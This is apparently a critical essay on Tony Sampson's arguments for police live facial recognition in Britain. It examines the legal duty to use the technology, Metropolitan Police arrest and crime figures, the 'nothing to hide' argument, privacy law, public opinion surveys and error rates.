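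The child might pass the *Osman* test if the police know who the child is and that the danger is immediate. Officers with a working system would then have a strong reason to add the child's photograph to the watchlist. But a duty to search for one child with existing cameras is much narrower than a duty to acquire cameras. To be ready for such an emergency, the railways would need equipment that could check every passenger at every station the child might use, and neither case obliges the police to build that in advance.

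A duty to use facial recognition also can't give the police a legal power they lack. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not acted in accordance with the law when using the technology. In the column, Sampson mistakenly writes that the court found no breach of the duty to act "in accordance with law", and he wonders when a court will have to consider whether failing to use facial recognition is unlawful. The government is likewise treating the technology as something to restrain. In its consultation, it asks how to keep use proportionate to the seriousness of the harm and which uses should need higher authorisation, according to UK Parliament's *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition*.

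Sampson's moral argument, which does not depend on any of these cases, is that police who leave an approved tool unused risk "a public verdict that they too could have done more but didn't", and that this risk grows the more they insist the technology is necessary. Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, often insists that it is. In June 2026 he said policing would fail if it could not use technology to keep pace with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

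Sampson is right that declining to use a tool is also a decision and can have victims. He made the same point in *What we talk about when we talk about biometrics and policing*, where he asked people to discuss the risk of not using a solution as well as the risk of using it. But with hindsight, we can find a tool that might have prevented almost any crime. The abuser in his example met the child online, so software that read every child's private messages might have caught him sooner, yet few people would blame the police for not installing it. The case for a tool depends on how much good it does compared with how much it harms everyone it watches.

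*Looking forward*, from the security magazine Intersec, makes the argument more carefully. It suggests that the ethics of not using new biometric systems deserve attention, especially if the systems "are shown to better protect vulnerable individuals compared with existing tools". Sampson's argument therefore depends heavily on its third premise, that the tools work.

### What has been stopping the police

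Sampson examined that premise in October 2024 in *Policing and facial recognition*, the column on which the essay of almost the same name is based. When he was commissioner, people constantly asked him some version of "If it's legal and it works, what's stopping them?" He replies that the question contains two "ifs" and a presumption.

Sampson warns that having an express power to do something is different from finding no law against it, and that the police sometimes have "more absence than expression". He says facial recognition had a shaky introduction around 2015 but has improved a great deal, and that critics who confront police chiefs with first-generation statistics are "jousting with fossils". He leaves each force and its supplier to establish whether it works now, using current evidence, as they would for any other equipment.

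Sampson accepts the presumption that the police are holding back, but only for live facial recognition, since retrospective searches were already widespread in England and Wales. He suspects the reason is what the public will accept, which he says nobody in Britain has "really tested". That is a sensible answer, but it does not fit easily with his chapter of the following year, where he gives public expectation as one reason the police may have to act.

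The police now show little reluctance to use facial recognition. In *Official Recognition*, Sampson welcomes a government white paper of January 2026 that makes live facial recognition central to police reform. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), the Metropolitan Police tested cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London, over the winter of 2025–26 and planned to have them in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026. Big Brother Watch wants the force to stop until Parliament has legislated. Sampson asks what has been stopping the police until now, but a reader in late 2026 has more reason to ask what they have achieved with the technology.

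### What the police figures show

The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, according to its statement *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including suspected rapists. By then the force had made over 1,400 such arrests in total, and more than 1,000 of those people had been charged or cautioned. A later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, puts the total number of arrests above 2,100.

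The cameras scan thousands of faces for each arrest. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports more than 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests for most of 2025, or about three arrests per 10,000 faces. For the six months in Croydon, Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 470,000 faces scanned and one false alert. The 173 arrests there amount to nearly four per 10,000 faces, a slightly higher rate. Sussex Police had scanned 180,000 faces and received 61 alerts, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

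The low number of arrests per face scanned is not in itself a failure, since most people on a street aren't wanted for anything. The system is evidently good at picking out the people who are. The Metropolitan Police reported false alerts for only 0.0003 per cent of the faces it scanned, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. That figure doesn't show how often an alert is wrong or whom the mistakes affect.

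Of the 962 people the police arrested, the courts wanted 549, more than half, and the Metropolitan Police itself wanted 347, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. Some of those the courts wanted had done terrible things, and others may only have missed a hearing. In Croydon, 37 of the 173 arrests were for breaching court-imposed conditions, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*.

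### Why an arrest count needs a comparison

An arrest is a benefit of the camera only if it would otherwise have happened much later or not at all. Police would soon have found some people on a watchlist at home, at work or in a routine traffic stop, while others would have stayed free for years. The IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London* reports that one woman arrested in Croydon had been wanted for more than 20 years after failing to appear in court over an assault. It is fair to credit the camera with her arrest, since ordinary policing had not led to it in all that time. But the total of 962 arrests doesn't show how many of the others would also have stayed free for years without the camera.

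The officers' time matters too. If, for illustration, ten officers were present, an arrest every 35 minutes means each arrest took nearly six hours of police time. The same officers might have made more or fewer arrests by working through a list of addresses. Sampson calls the technology inexpensive, but to test that, someone would have to give a similar team the same hours and the same list of wanted people without the cameras.

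Arrests are also only a means of reducing harm. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 per cent during the pilot compared with the same six months a year earlier, and that violence against women and girls fell by 21 per cent. According to the IET, the force said that facial recognition "led to" the overall reduction. The figures don't support a claim that strong, because they compare Croydon only with itself a year earlier.

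The simplest way to improve on this is to subtract the change in a similar place that had no cameras:

effect = (Croydon after − Croydon before) − (similar town after − similar town before)

If crime in the other town had fallen by 8 per cent over the same months, the cameras could account for at most 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's 10.5 per cent fall. If crime there had risen by 5 per cent, the cameras' effect would look larger than the force's figure.

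That second town would be useful because the police chose Croydon partly for its high crime rate, so some of the improvement might have come anyway, as it might in shops that install the technology after a bad spell. Murder also fell to a record low across London, so something may have been reducing violence in places without cameras too. The force credits facial recognition with contributing to that wider fall, but murder also fell steeply in many American cities, where police rarely use live cameras of this kind.

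The presence of officers is another possible cause. In *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (2019), Anthony Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies and found that concentrating police on small high-crime areas generally reduces crime there without simply moving it nearby. A facial recognition deployment also concentrates officers in a small area, but adds a camera. In Croydon, police made 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes of operation, so the camera ran for about 100 hours, little more than 2 per cent of the six months. For the camera to have caused most of the fall, either the people arrested must have been responsible for a good deal of crime, or others must have stayed away because they did not know when it was switched on. Both are possible. But many attacks on women take place at home, where the camera cannot see them, so the 21 per cent fall is particularly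 hard to explain by deterrence.

The Croydon comparison could also understate the effect, because the police had already made some use of facial recognition vans there in the earlier period. The two totals are not enough to tell which of these errors is larger.

A study with a proper comparison group gives Sampson some support. In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues used data on 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020 to compare changes in cities whose police adopted facial recognition with changes in cities whose police had not. Adoption was associated with lower rates of murder and other serious violence. But the cities chose when to adopt it, and a police department that buys this software may also be hiring detectives and buying other equipment in the same years. American police have also mainly used the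 technology to search stored photographs for suspects. The study is therefore better evidence for retrospective searches, where the legal duty is also most plausible, than for cameras that scan a crowd.

The new London cameras would be a good opportunity to find out more. The police could list suitable streets, choose at random which get cameras first, and send the same number of officers to all of them. The results might prove Rowley right that live facial recognition "works". So far the evidence shows that it finds wanted people, which is useful, but not that officers make a street safer with it than without it.

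### Where the police should point the cameras

Another essay is about where the police should focus their AI-driven surveillance. It probably grew out of Sampson's October 2024 column *Facial recognition and perpetrator focus*, which discusses a remark about drink-spiking by Alex Davies-Jones, a justice minister. She had called for a "culture shift" towards stopping offenders rather than expecting everyone else to change their behaviour. Sampson agrees and thinks facial recognition can help.

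Sampson's model is pub watch, a voluntary scheme that British licensees have run for decades. They used to fax one another photographs of known troublemakers so that every pub in a town could refuse them entry. Facial recognition does this faster and on a larger scale, and he argues that it can also leave clear records. He adds that some retailers report a drop of "up to 70%" in attacks and abuse against their staff, but he gives no source. That figure is far above the 16 per cent that evaluators estimated in New Zealand's supermarkets.

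The column is mostly about bars and shops, and its main idea needs some care when applied to the police. A camera can identify only people already on a watchlist. It won't recognise a man who spikes a drink for the first time, or one who has done it often but never been identified. The camera also has to scan everyone who passes, so it doesn't literally focus on the perpetrator, as Sampson says it does. The police can, however, narrow the watchlist and limit where and when they search. Sampson warns about function creep, the tendency to find new uses for a system once it exists, and asks for legal safeguards against it.

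His strongest example of focus is in another column, *Is this the perfect use case for police facial recognition?* A man sets off a smoke bomb on a crowded New York subway train, shoots ten people and escapes. The police know who he is, and he is armed and still somewhere in the subway system. It is hard to object to searching the station cameras for that one face. (In the real case, in April 2022, police arrested Frank James the next day, after a call to their tip line that he had apparently made himself.)

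The examples of the gunman and the groomed child are persuasive because each involves a known person and an immediate danger of serious violence, which is also where the law comes closest to requiring the police to act. Most arrests the Metropolitan Police makes with live facial recognition are less urgent, and it usually uses the cameras to look for a long list of wanted people rather than to respond to an emergency. That may still be a reasonable use of a lawful power, but Sampson can't justify it by a duty that arises in cases like the gunman's. A police force guided by that duty would probably keep a much shorter watchlist and use the cameras less often.

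## Nothing to hide, privacy and what the public accepts

Nearly everyone a live camera scans is someone the police are not looking for. The traditional reassurance is that people who have done nothing wrong have nothing to worry about. In the 2025 chapter, Sampson calls this a fallacy and says it obstructs public acceptance of the technology. In *Remember Privacy?*, he directs anyone still tempted by it to chapter 12 of the book.

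### Cressida Dick's version of the argument

Sampson's main example is a speech that Dame Cressida Dick, then Metropolitan Police Commissioner, gave in February 2020 to the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank. The force had just begun to use live facial recognition routinely. Sampson quotes Dick as saying that the cameras scan but do not store images of her and her "fellow law-abiding citizens", and that concern about this "feels much, much, much smaller" than the public's expectation that the police will keep them safe from "a knife through the chest".

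Sampson takes the words "law-abiding citizens" as a sign of the old fallacy. Dick's argument is better than that, though. The slogan implies that innocent people lose nothing, whereas Dick implies that they lose a little and gain a lot. Spelled out, it goes something like this:

1. The software almost immediately deletes a passer-by's template unless it matches the watchlist.
2. The scan therefore costs an innocent person very little.
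3. The cameras help to prevent serious violence.
4. So innocent people should accept the scan.

Six months later, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in *Bridges* on other grounds, but it agreed that the effect on Ed Bridges's own private life was negligible. It added that a negligible effect does not become weighty just because many other people experienced it too. A good rebuttal of "nothing to hide" has to address this argument as well as the slogan.

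### Sampson's six objections

Sampson first published his objections in May 2021, three months after he became commissioner, in a government blog post called *If you've done nothing wrong…*. He counts five but splits one in two, and the 2025 chapter repeats all six with small changes.

He begins with the burden of proof. Under the slogan, people have to prove a negative, that they have done nothing wrong, when the state should have to prove guilt. This hardly weakens Dick's argument, because a passer-by whose face matches nobody doesn't have to prove anything, but it does apply to someone the system picks out by mistake. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, quotes Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, who says such people are "forced to prove their innocence". The blog post also contains a stronger form of the point, that anyone who intrudes on a fundamental right should have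 to justify doing so. Dick therefore needs evidence for her third premise, and the police have so far shown that the cameras find wanted people, not that they prevent stabbings.

Sampson then discusses the authority of databases. If a computer lists someone as a wrongdoer, that person has to disprove the entry, or discredit the whole system if the computer is faulty. His example is the Post Office scandal, in which the Horizon software reported shortfalls that did not exist, and between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local branches. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and its supplier held most of that evidence.

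Sampson lists trust in databases and errors in them as separate objections, but they do most harm in combination, and together they refute the "nothing to hide" slogan. The branch managers had done nothing wrong and still had a great deal to worry about, as did Byron Long, whom a shop in Cardiff wrongly listed as a thief. The two objections are less decisive against Dick, who could reply that an officer checks every alert and that most mistakes end with a short conversation. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the system is wrong and how willing officers are to disbelieve it.

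The objection that Sampson calls "accept or admit" is harder to follow. He says the slogan presents a false choice between being innocent and unconcerned and being guilty and worried, and that it relies on all state intrusion being benign. He adds that an innocent defendant facing a trusted record may do best to plead guilty, which makes the record look right. Some of the branch managers did exactly that, and English courts still take up to a third off a sentence for an early guilty plea. This is a real injustice, but a mistaken eyewitness could equally cause it, so it tells us little about surveillance in particular.

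His remark about benign intrusion is more damaging to Dick's argument. She takes it for granted that the police will go on deleting templates and put only suitable people on the watchlist. *Nothing to hide nothing to fear retorts* (Sharp, 2014) reproduces an interview in which the historian Quentin Skinner explains why relying on the police in this way might matter even if they do both. He says liberals think people are free as long as nobody coerces them, while republicans think the mere possibility of coercion makes people unfree. On the republican view, a passer-by who relies on the good behaviour of the police has already lost some freedom. Taken literally, this view would rule out having a police force, so republicans generally ask for laws and courts that keep such power under control. Skinner's point is therefore a better argument for binding rules on facial recognition than for abolishing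 it.

Sampson also says that police culture leads officers to treat an objection as a sign of guilt, much as they treat a suspect's request for a lawyer. He gives no evidence for this, and Dick's argument doesn't depend on it, since she could accept that every objector is honest. But something similar happened during a Metropolitan Police trial in Romford in early 2019, when a man covered his face as he walked towards the cameras. Officers stopped him, photographed him and, after an argument, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour.

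The last objection concerns the word "wrong". Sampson asks whether it includes speeding, taking a day off sick when well, or looking for loopholes in the lockdown rules. Almost everyone has done something like this, but that is a weak reply to Dick, because the police don't put people on a watchlist for lying to their employers. His stronger point is that rules change after a system is in place, and that people who have given up their old rights don't receive new ones. A month after Dick's speech, the government made it an offence in England to leave home without a reasonable excuse, so a citizen who was "law-abiding" in February could have become an offender in March by taking a walk that didn't qualify.

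Of the six objections, this one most weakens the careful version of the argument. Dick describes the watchlist as it stands on the day, but a police force can widen it without a change in the law. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, the police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching civil orders or notification rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The other 79 were apparently keeping to their conditions. Many people will be glad that the police checked, but the police were no longer using the cameras only to find people they wanted to arrest.

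### What people hide besides wrongdoing

Daniel Solove, an American law professor, published the best-known critique of the argument in 2007, *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*. He starts by setting out a strong version of the argument, which Sampson doesn't do. In Solove's version, few officials will see the information, most of it is harmless, and the gain in security is large. This is close to what Dick said thirteen years later.

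Solove's main reply is that the argument mistakes privacy for hiding bad things. In an article for the University of Cambridge, the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft likewise dismisses the "curious idea" that whatever people do in secret must be immoral or illegal. Solove instead sees privacy as protection against a family of related problems, many of which involve no secret. He illustrates these with Franz Kafka's *The Trial* rather than George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, because Kafka's hero knows that officials have a case against him but cannot find out what it is.

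Three of Solove's problems are useful for judging facial recognition. "Aggregation" means combining harmless facts until they reveal something sensitive. One scan shows that a woman walked down a street, but a year of stored scans would show where she worships, whom she sees and which clinic she attends. "Secondary use" means collecting information for one purpose and using it for another, as the police do when they search the custody photographs of people they never charged. "Exclusion" means keeping people from knowing about or correcting their own records. Warren Rajah experienced a mild form of this when he had to send Facewatch his passport to learn that it held nothing on him.

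A British case shows how camera footage can harm an innocent person. In August 1995 a council camera in Brentwood, Essex, filmed Geoffrey Peck holding a knife shortly after he had tried to kill himself. The operator alerted the police, who got him medical help. The council later gave the pictures to newspapers and broadcasters to advertise the success of its cameras, and people who knew Peck recognised him. In 2003 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that releasing the pictures had violated his right to respect for his private life. Peck had committed no crime, and the camera may well have saved his life, but the council's later use of the pictures harmed him.

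Most of Sampson's objections concern people whom the state wrongly treats as guilty. Solove's also cover the people Dick was talking about, those like Peck whom nobody accuses of anything. Solove also disputes how Dick weighs safety against privacy. Supporters of surveillance tend to set the safety of the whole public against the privacy of one person, although privacy also benefits everyone. They also tend to compare having a system with having none, when the real choice is often between a system with oversight and one without it.

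Solove compares many privacy harms to pollution, which builds up from small acts. That comparison conflicts with the Court of Appeal's refusal to multiply a negligible effect by the number of people scanned. The court was considering two occasions when Bridges had been near the cameras, and neither seems to have done him much harm. But Solove's comparison seems the better guide to a permanent network that scans the same commuters twice a day.

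### Whether privacy is a right or a freedom

In *Remember Privacy?* Sampson asks whether privacy is "a right or a freedom", and says only that it is difficult to define. Legal theorists usually say that people are free to do something if they have no duty not to do it, and that they have a right to it if somebody else has a duty to respect it. Everyone is free to walk down the street unnoticed, but a neighbour who happens to look out of the window has done nothing wrong. If walkers also have a right to privacy against the police, the police must either leave them alone or justify watching them. The distinction matters because new technology can end the freedom without anyone breaking a duty, but cannot end the right in the same way.

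Sampson comes close to treating privacy as a freedom that technology has nearly abolished. In his March 2026 column *Whatever happened to privacy?*, he writes that lawyers have shaped privacy policy until now but that privacy has "already become a technological concept". Dashcams, doorbells and drones can record anyone, and software can find that person in the recordings long afterwards. He ends by suggesting that the question may be less about rights than about how far it is possible, "let alone reasonable", to expect not to be seen. He is just as resigned in *Surveillance, identity and the right to go missing*, where he asks whether people have a right or a freedom to disappear and replies that the "ship has sailed".

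The danger in this reasoning is that a government could shrink the right to privacy by putting up more cameras. Courts often protect the privacy that people can reasonably expect, and those expectations may simply follow the technology. The US Supreme Court noticed the problem in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It said that if the government announced on television that officials would now enter any home without a warrant, people might stop expecting privacy at home, but that should not settle what the law protects.

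Sampson draws on a later American case, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which also counts against his pessimism. Investigators had obtained 127 days of phone location records, nearly 13,000 points, for a man they suspected of robbery. Although almost everyone carried a phone by then and the records belonged to the phone companies, the court held that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. It treated the power of the technology as a reason for more protection, partly basing its decision on the "near perfect surveillance" that the records allow.

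Sampson is right that Britain has no free-standing right to privacy, but article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people a qualified right to respect for their private life. The police and other public authorities may interfere with it only if the interference is lawful and necessary for a legitimate purpose. The right extends to public places, because private life includes what the European Court calls a "zone of interaction" between a person and others. (Sampson describes the zone as a connection between private life and the state, but the court's phrase refers to dealings with other people.) In the first *Bridges* judgment, in 2019, the High Court held that facial recognition interferes with this right even when the software deletes a template at once. Dick could therefore argue that the interference was small, but not that there was none.

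The law is less settled between private individuals. Sampson gives the example of a new offence of sharing intimate images. The accused has a defence if the photograph was taken in a public place and they believed that the person in it had no reasonable expectation of privacy. He observes that ordinary people must now judge one another's expectations, and that the courts have yet to say how. He is also right to worry that, in practice, a legal right against police cameras protects someone less if their neighbours record the whole street and give the police whatever they ask for.

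### The policing privacy paradox

In his chapter, Sampson describes "a paradox for policing". People give personal data and pictures of their faces to banks, shops and travel companies, and they buy doorbell cameras to protect their homes. Yet they resist when the police use similar tools to keep them safe.

He bases this on a broader "privacy paradox" in research on online behaviour, where people say they worry about privacy but do little to protect it. Barry Brown described it in 2001 after finding that shoppers with such worries still used loyalty cards. Sampson says later research supports the idea and cites a study by Tobias Dienlin and Sabine Trepte, whose title asks whether the paradox is "a relic of the past". Their results support the idea less than he suggests. They reproduced the paradox when they asked the usual broad questions about privacy concerns, but it largely disappeared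 when they asked about attitudes and intentions towards particular kinds of privacy.

The policing version depends on the factual claim that people accept companies' use of the technology but resist police use. In February 2025, the research agency Revealing Reality surveyed 3,216 people across the United Kingdom for the ICO, asking how comfortable they would be with various uses of facial recognition. 71 per cent were comfortable with using it to unlock a phone, 68 per cent with banks using it and 63 per cent with the police using it, while 18 per cent were uncomfortable with police use. Comfort with police use was only five to eight percentage points lower than with the other two uses, and most people were comfortable with all three.

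In the same survey, however, 78 per cent were comfortable with the police using facial recognition to find missing people and 77 per cent with using it to identify suspects after an incident, both higher than the figure for phones. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public attitudes to facial recognition technology* (2019) also found that the public did not trust the private sector to use the technology ethically. So although the paradox may describe some individuals well, it doesn't describe the British public.

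Even those people may be consistent. A phone compares its owner's face with one stored template, and the owner can type in a passcode if the phone makes a mistake. A police camera compares a stranger's face with thousands of templates, and an officer may stop the stranger because of a mistaken match. The phone's owner also chose the feature and can turn it off, while people can avoid the camera only by staying off the street. Doorbell cameras are even easier to explain, because the people who buy them are mostly filming others.

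Sampson accepts much of this. He writes that customers can opt out or limit what they share, whereas the relationship between citizen and state is not an economic exchange and seldom rests on express consent. The police, unlike banks, can also search and arrest people and help to prosecute them. He concludes that the police cannot take people's enthusiasm for gadgets as support for police cameras, a mistake he thinks Dick made.

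The difference between companies and the state is easy to exaggerate. The police may obtain a company's data, and shoppers have little say in whether a supermarket scans their faces. The police also answer to courts, inspectors and elected politicians in ways that most companies do not, so it isn't irrational to trust them more than a shop. It is probably more useful to ask whether people can refuse a particular use of surveillance, and what happens to them if it goes wrong.

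### What the surveys show

Sampson wrote in 2024 that nobody had really tested British attitudes to live facial recognition. Several organisations have since tried. The most reliable survey is the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), which used a random sample of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in January 2025. It found that 64 per cent of respondents supported police use of facial recognition and 11 per cent opposed it. Only 14 per cent supported it strongly. The Home Office also pays for the technology, and its staff helped to write the questions, but POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that independent researchers found similar results.

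Respondents supported some uses more than others. The Home Office described a police van scanning faces in a public place for suspects, and reports that 88 per cent found this acceptable: 24 per cent always, 35 per cent usually and 29 per cent only sometimes. In a high-crime area, 79 per cent thought live facial recognition always or usually acceptable, against 36 per cent in a low-crime area. For airports, 81 per cent found it acceptable, compared with 61 per cent for shopping centres and high streets and 37 per cent for residential streets.

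Opposition was just as flexible. About 8 per cent said that the police should never use live facial recognition to look for suspects. When the Home Office then showed these people a list of offences, 54 per cent accepted it for murder, and only 30 per cent still rejected it for every offence. Sampson's examples of a gunman and a groomed child are well chosen to persuade such people, but we can infer little from them about whether the same people would accept its use to find someone who missed a court date.

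Many respondents also knew little about what they were judging. Only a quarter had heard a lot or a fair amount about the police using facial recognition, and 11 per cent had never heard of it. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* found significant gaps in people's knowledge of how little regulation there is. It is based on a June 2025 survey of more than 2,000 adults, carried out with the campaign group Liberty.

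Answers also depend on how the question is asked. The Home Office gave people a list of possible benefits, and 23 per cent chose feeling personally safer. In February 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 970 adults in England and Wales how they would feel about facial recognition vans on their local high street, and 54 per cent said they would feel safer. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports that 53 per cent would accept less privacy in public if it helped the police to catch more criminals, while 24 per cent put privacy first. That question has Dick's third premise built into it, so people who doubted that the cameras work had to imagine that they do.

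*Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) reports a poll that put the nothing-to-hide argument to 2,000 British adults. The research company Opinium found that 54 per cent agreed that people who have not committed a crime should not worry about the police using facial recognition, but 61 per cent feared that an error could wrongly implicate them in an incident. At least 15 per cent must therefore have agreed with the argument and still feared being wrongly implicated. Face Int, a company that sells facial verification and advertises its concern for privacy, paid for the poll, and this may have influenced the choice of questions.

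#### The Sheffield Hallam consultation

The survey that Sampson relies on most is about AI in general. In September 2025 CENTRIC, the research centre at Sheffield Hallam where he is a professor, published a consultation of 10,114 people across the United Kingdom, aged from 14 to over 85. According to Sheffield Hallam University's *National consultation reveals public support for AI in policing* (2025), 61.3 per cent supported the police using AI and 64 per cent thought it made the police more capable. The announcement does not explain how the centre found its respondents or worded the questions, and the sample may not be representative despite its size.

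Public support for police use of AI came with conditions. Of those surveyed, 75.5 per cent wanted mandatory accountability processes before the police deploy AI, and fewer than 20 per cent thought there was enough accountability already. Of 32 possible uses, respondents were most willing to accept AI that identifies people involved in child sexual exploitation or terrorism. They were least willing to let it handle core services such as emergency calls. Nearly 40 per cent would not contribute their own data to train police systems, so many people seem to want the police to have the technology without supplying data for it themselves.

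In his column *UK citizens say the police should be using AI*, Sampson writes that the 61.3 per cent supported AI "provided it came with strong accountability", oversight and safeguards. The university's announcement reports the support and the demand for accountability as separate findings, so some supporters may have wanted no conditions, and some people who wanted conditions may have opposed AI altogether. Sampson's version suits the book's argument and the centre, which has developed an accountability framework and an accompanying software tool for police forces. He is open about the connection with the framework, and the column gives his post at the centre. The consultation is weaker evidence about facial recognition than the Home Office and ICO surveys, which asked about it directly.

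#### Resistance and distrust

Surveys are less useful for explaining what people do when they object. Ezzeddine (2024) studied this in a doctoral thesis at Sheffield Hallam, *Artificial Intelligence in Law Enforcement Surveillance*, using in-depth interviews, online experiments and "privacy walks". Participants ranged from those who cautiously accepted police use of AI to those who actively resisted it and had developed ways to protect themselves. Some saw possible security benefits, while many were deeply concerned about privacy and who owned their data. Studies like this can reveal reasons that a questionnaire would miss, but they cannot show how common those reasons are.

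In the Home Office survey, 4 per cent of people said they would completely avoid a public area if they knew the police were using live facial recognition there, and another 17 per cent would consider avoiding it or spending less time there. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to give these answers. Two-thirds of all respondents said it would make no difference, and 8 per cent would be more willing to go. These answers are only a rough guide to what people will do, but if even a small fraction of those who said they might stay away did avoid a high street, that would be a harm that Dick's argument leaves out.

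Support also depended heavily on trust. Among people who trusted the police completely, 81 per cent supported facial recognition, compared with 30 per cent of those who did not trust them at all. Black respondents and people under 35 were more likely than others to oppose it. Dick was probably right that most people would accept the scan, but she was asking everyone to trust the police to behave well, and some people have more reason than others to doubt that they will.

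## How often facial recognition is wrong, and about whom

People who distrust the police often say that facial recognition makes more mistakes with women and darker-skinned people. In the 2025 chapter, Sampson repeats his remark that critics who cite old figures are "jousting with fossils", because a decade "is an aeon in biometric technology". He mentions a newer test that the Metropolitan Police commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, but the manuscript in his university's archive doesn't give the result. Its footnote on early bias reads "REF", the one on the laboratory's report reads "which found that xxxxx", and the one on critics who cite old figures is blank. The published chapter may fill these gaps.

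He probably has two studies in mind. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The software got up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women wrong, but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them, however. In 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray examined the Metropolitan Police's early trials and could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. The police preferred to say that their system was wrong about one face in 1,000, which could also be true because it counts errors among all the faces scanned rather than only among the matches.

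### What the error rates measure

Two rates describe how well a live system performs:

- The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognises as they pass the camera.
- The false positive rate is the share of people not on the watchlist for whom the system wrongly reports a match.

How often facial recognition is wrong, and about whom, depends on the threshold that the operator sets. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use, with an unusually long list of 178,000 faces. At a threshold of 0.56, the software recognised 94 per cent of the people it was supposed to find and gave false alerts for 1.15 per cent of the others who passed. At 0.64, it gave no false alerts but recognised only 79 per cent of the people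 it was supposed to find.

Neither rate tells an officer how far to trust an alert, because that also depends on how many passers-by are on the watchlist. Suppose that 50,000 people pass a camera and five of them are on the list. The system recognises 89 per cent of those five and gives one false alert for every 6,000 other people:

true alerts = 5 × 0.89 ≈ 4

false alerts = 49,995 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 8

share of alerts that are right = 4.45 ÷ (4.45 + 8.33) ≈ 35 per cent

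About two alerts in three are wrong, although the system is right about more than 99.98 per cent of the people who pass. People who are not on the list outnumber those who are by 10,000 to one, so even very rare mistakes about them produce more alerts than correct matches do. If 50 of the passers-by were on the list instead of five, the same software would be right in about 84 per cent of its alerts.

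This example uses Mansfield's rates for the software's default threshold of 0.6 and a watchlist of 10,000. The table repeats the calculation with other published rates, again for 50,000 passers-by and five wanted people.

| System and setting | Watchlist | Detection rate | False alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC, earlier version | 2,000–4,000 | 72% | 1 in 1,000 | 3.6 | 50 | 7% |
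| NEC, threshold 0.6 | 10,000 | 89% | 1 in 6,000 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 35% |
| Corsight, threshold 55 | 18,000 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 34% |
| Corsight, threshold 60 | 18,000 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 63% |
| Corsight, threshold 55 | 1,800 | 89% | 1 in 57,000 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 84% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | varies | 79% (assumed) | 1 in 300,000 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 96% |

Sampson is right that the old NEC figures no longer describe the system. The Corsight figures come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of a rival product that scores similarity on its own scale. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software performed much like NEC's had in the earlier test. Raising the threshold or shortening the watchlist made far more difference than the choice of product.

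The last row of the table uses results from the street. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces and received 2,077 alerts, of which it counted ten as false. More than 99 per cent of its alerts were right, compared with 96 per cent in the table, because its cameras found someone on the watchlist about once in 1,500 faces rather than once in 10,000. Police in Western Australia reported nine mistaken alerts in 1.38 million faces, according to *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-matching software.

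These rates are much lower than the one in the worked example, probably in part because the police use stricter settings. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a government data release on cameras at Holyhead, records a threshold of 0.64, at which Mansfield found no false alerts. Over three days and ten sailings, the system scanned 2,038 faces and gave no alerts of any kind.

Street results cannot show how many wanted people the system misses, because nobody knows who walked past unrecognised, so the table uses the laboratory's 79 per cent for the Metropolitan Police. The laboratory's detection rates are probably higher than those on the street, because it photographed its volunteers for the watchlist on the day they walked past the cameras and told them not to look down at their phones. A custody photograph may be years old.

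### Whom the live systems get wrong

For the 2023 report, the laboratory recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies that supply film extras, along with some police cadets. In the summer of 2022 they made about 4,000 passes through the crowds at five police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. The laboratory later ran the recorded video against custody photographs of other people, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. Any match between a participant and one of those photographs was a mistake.

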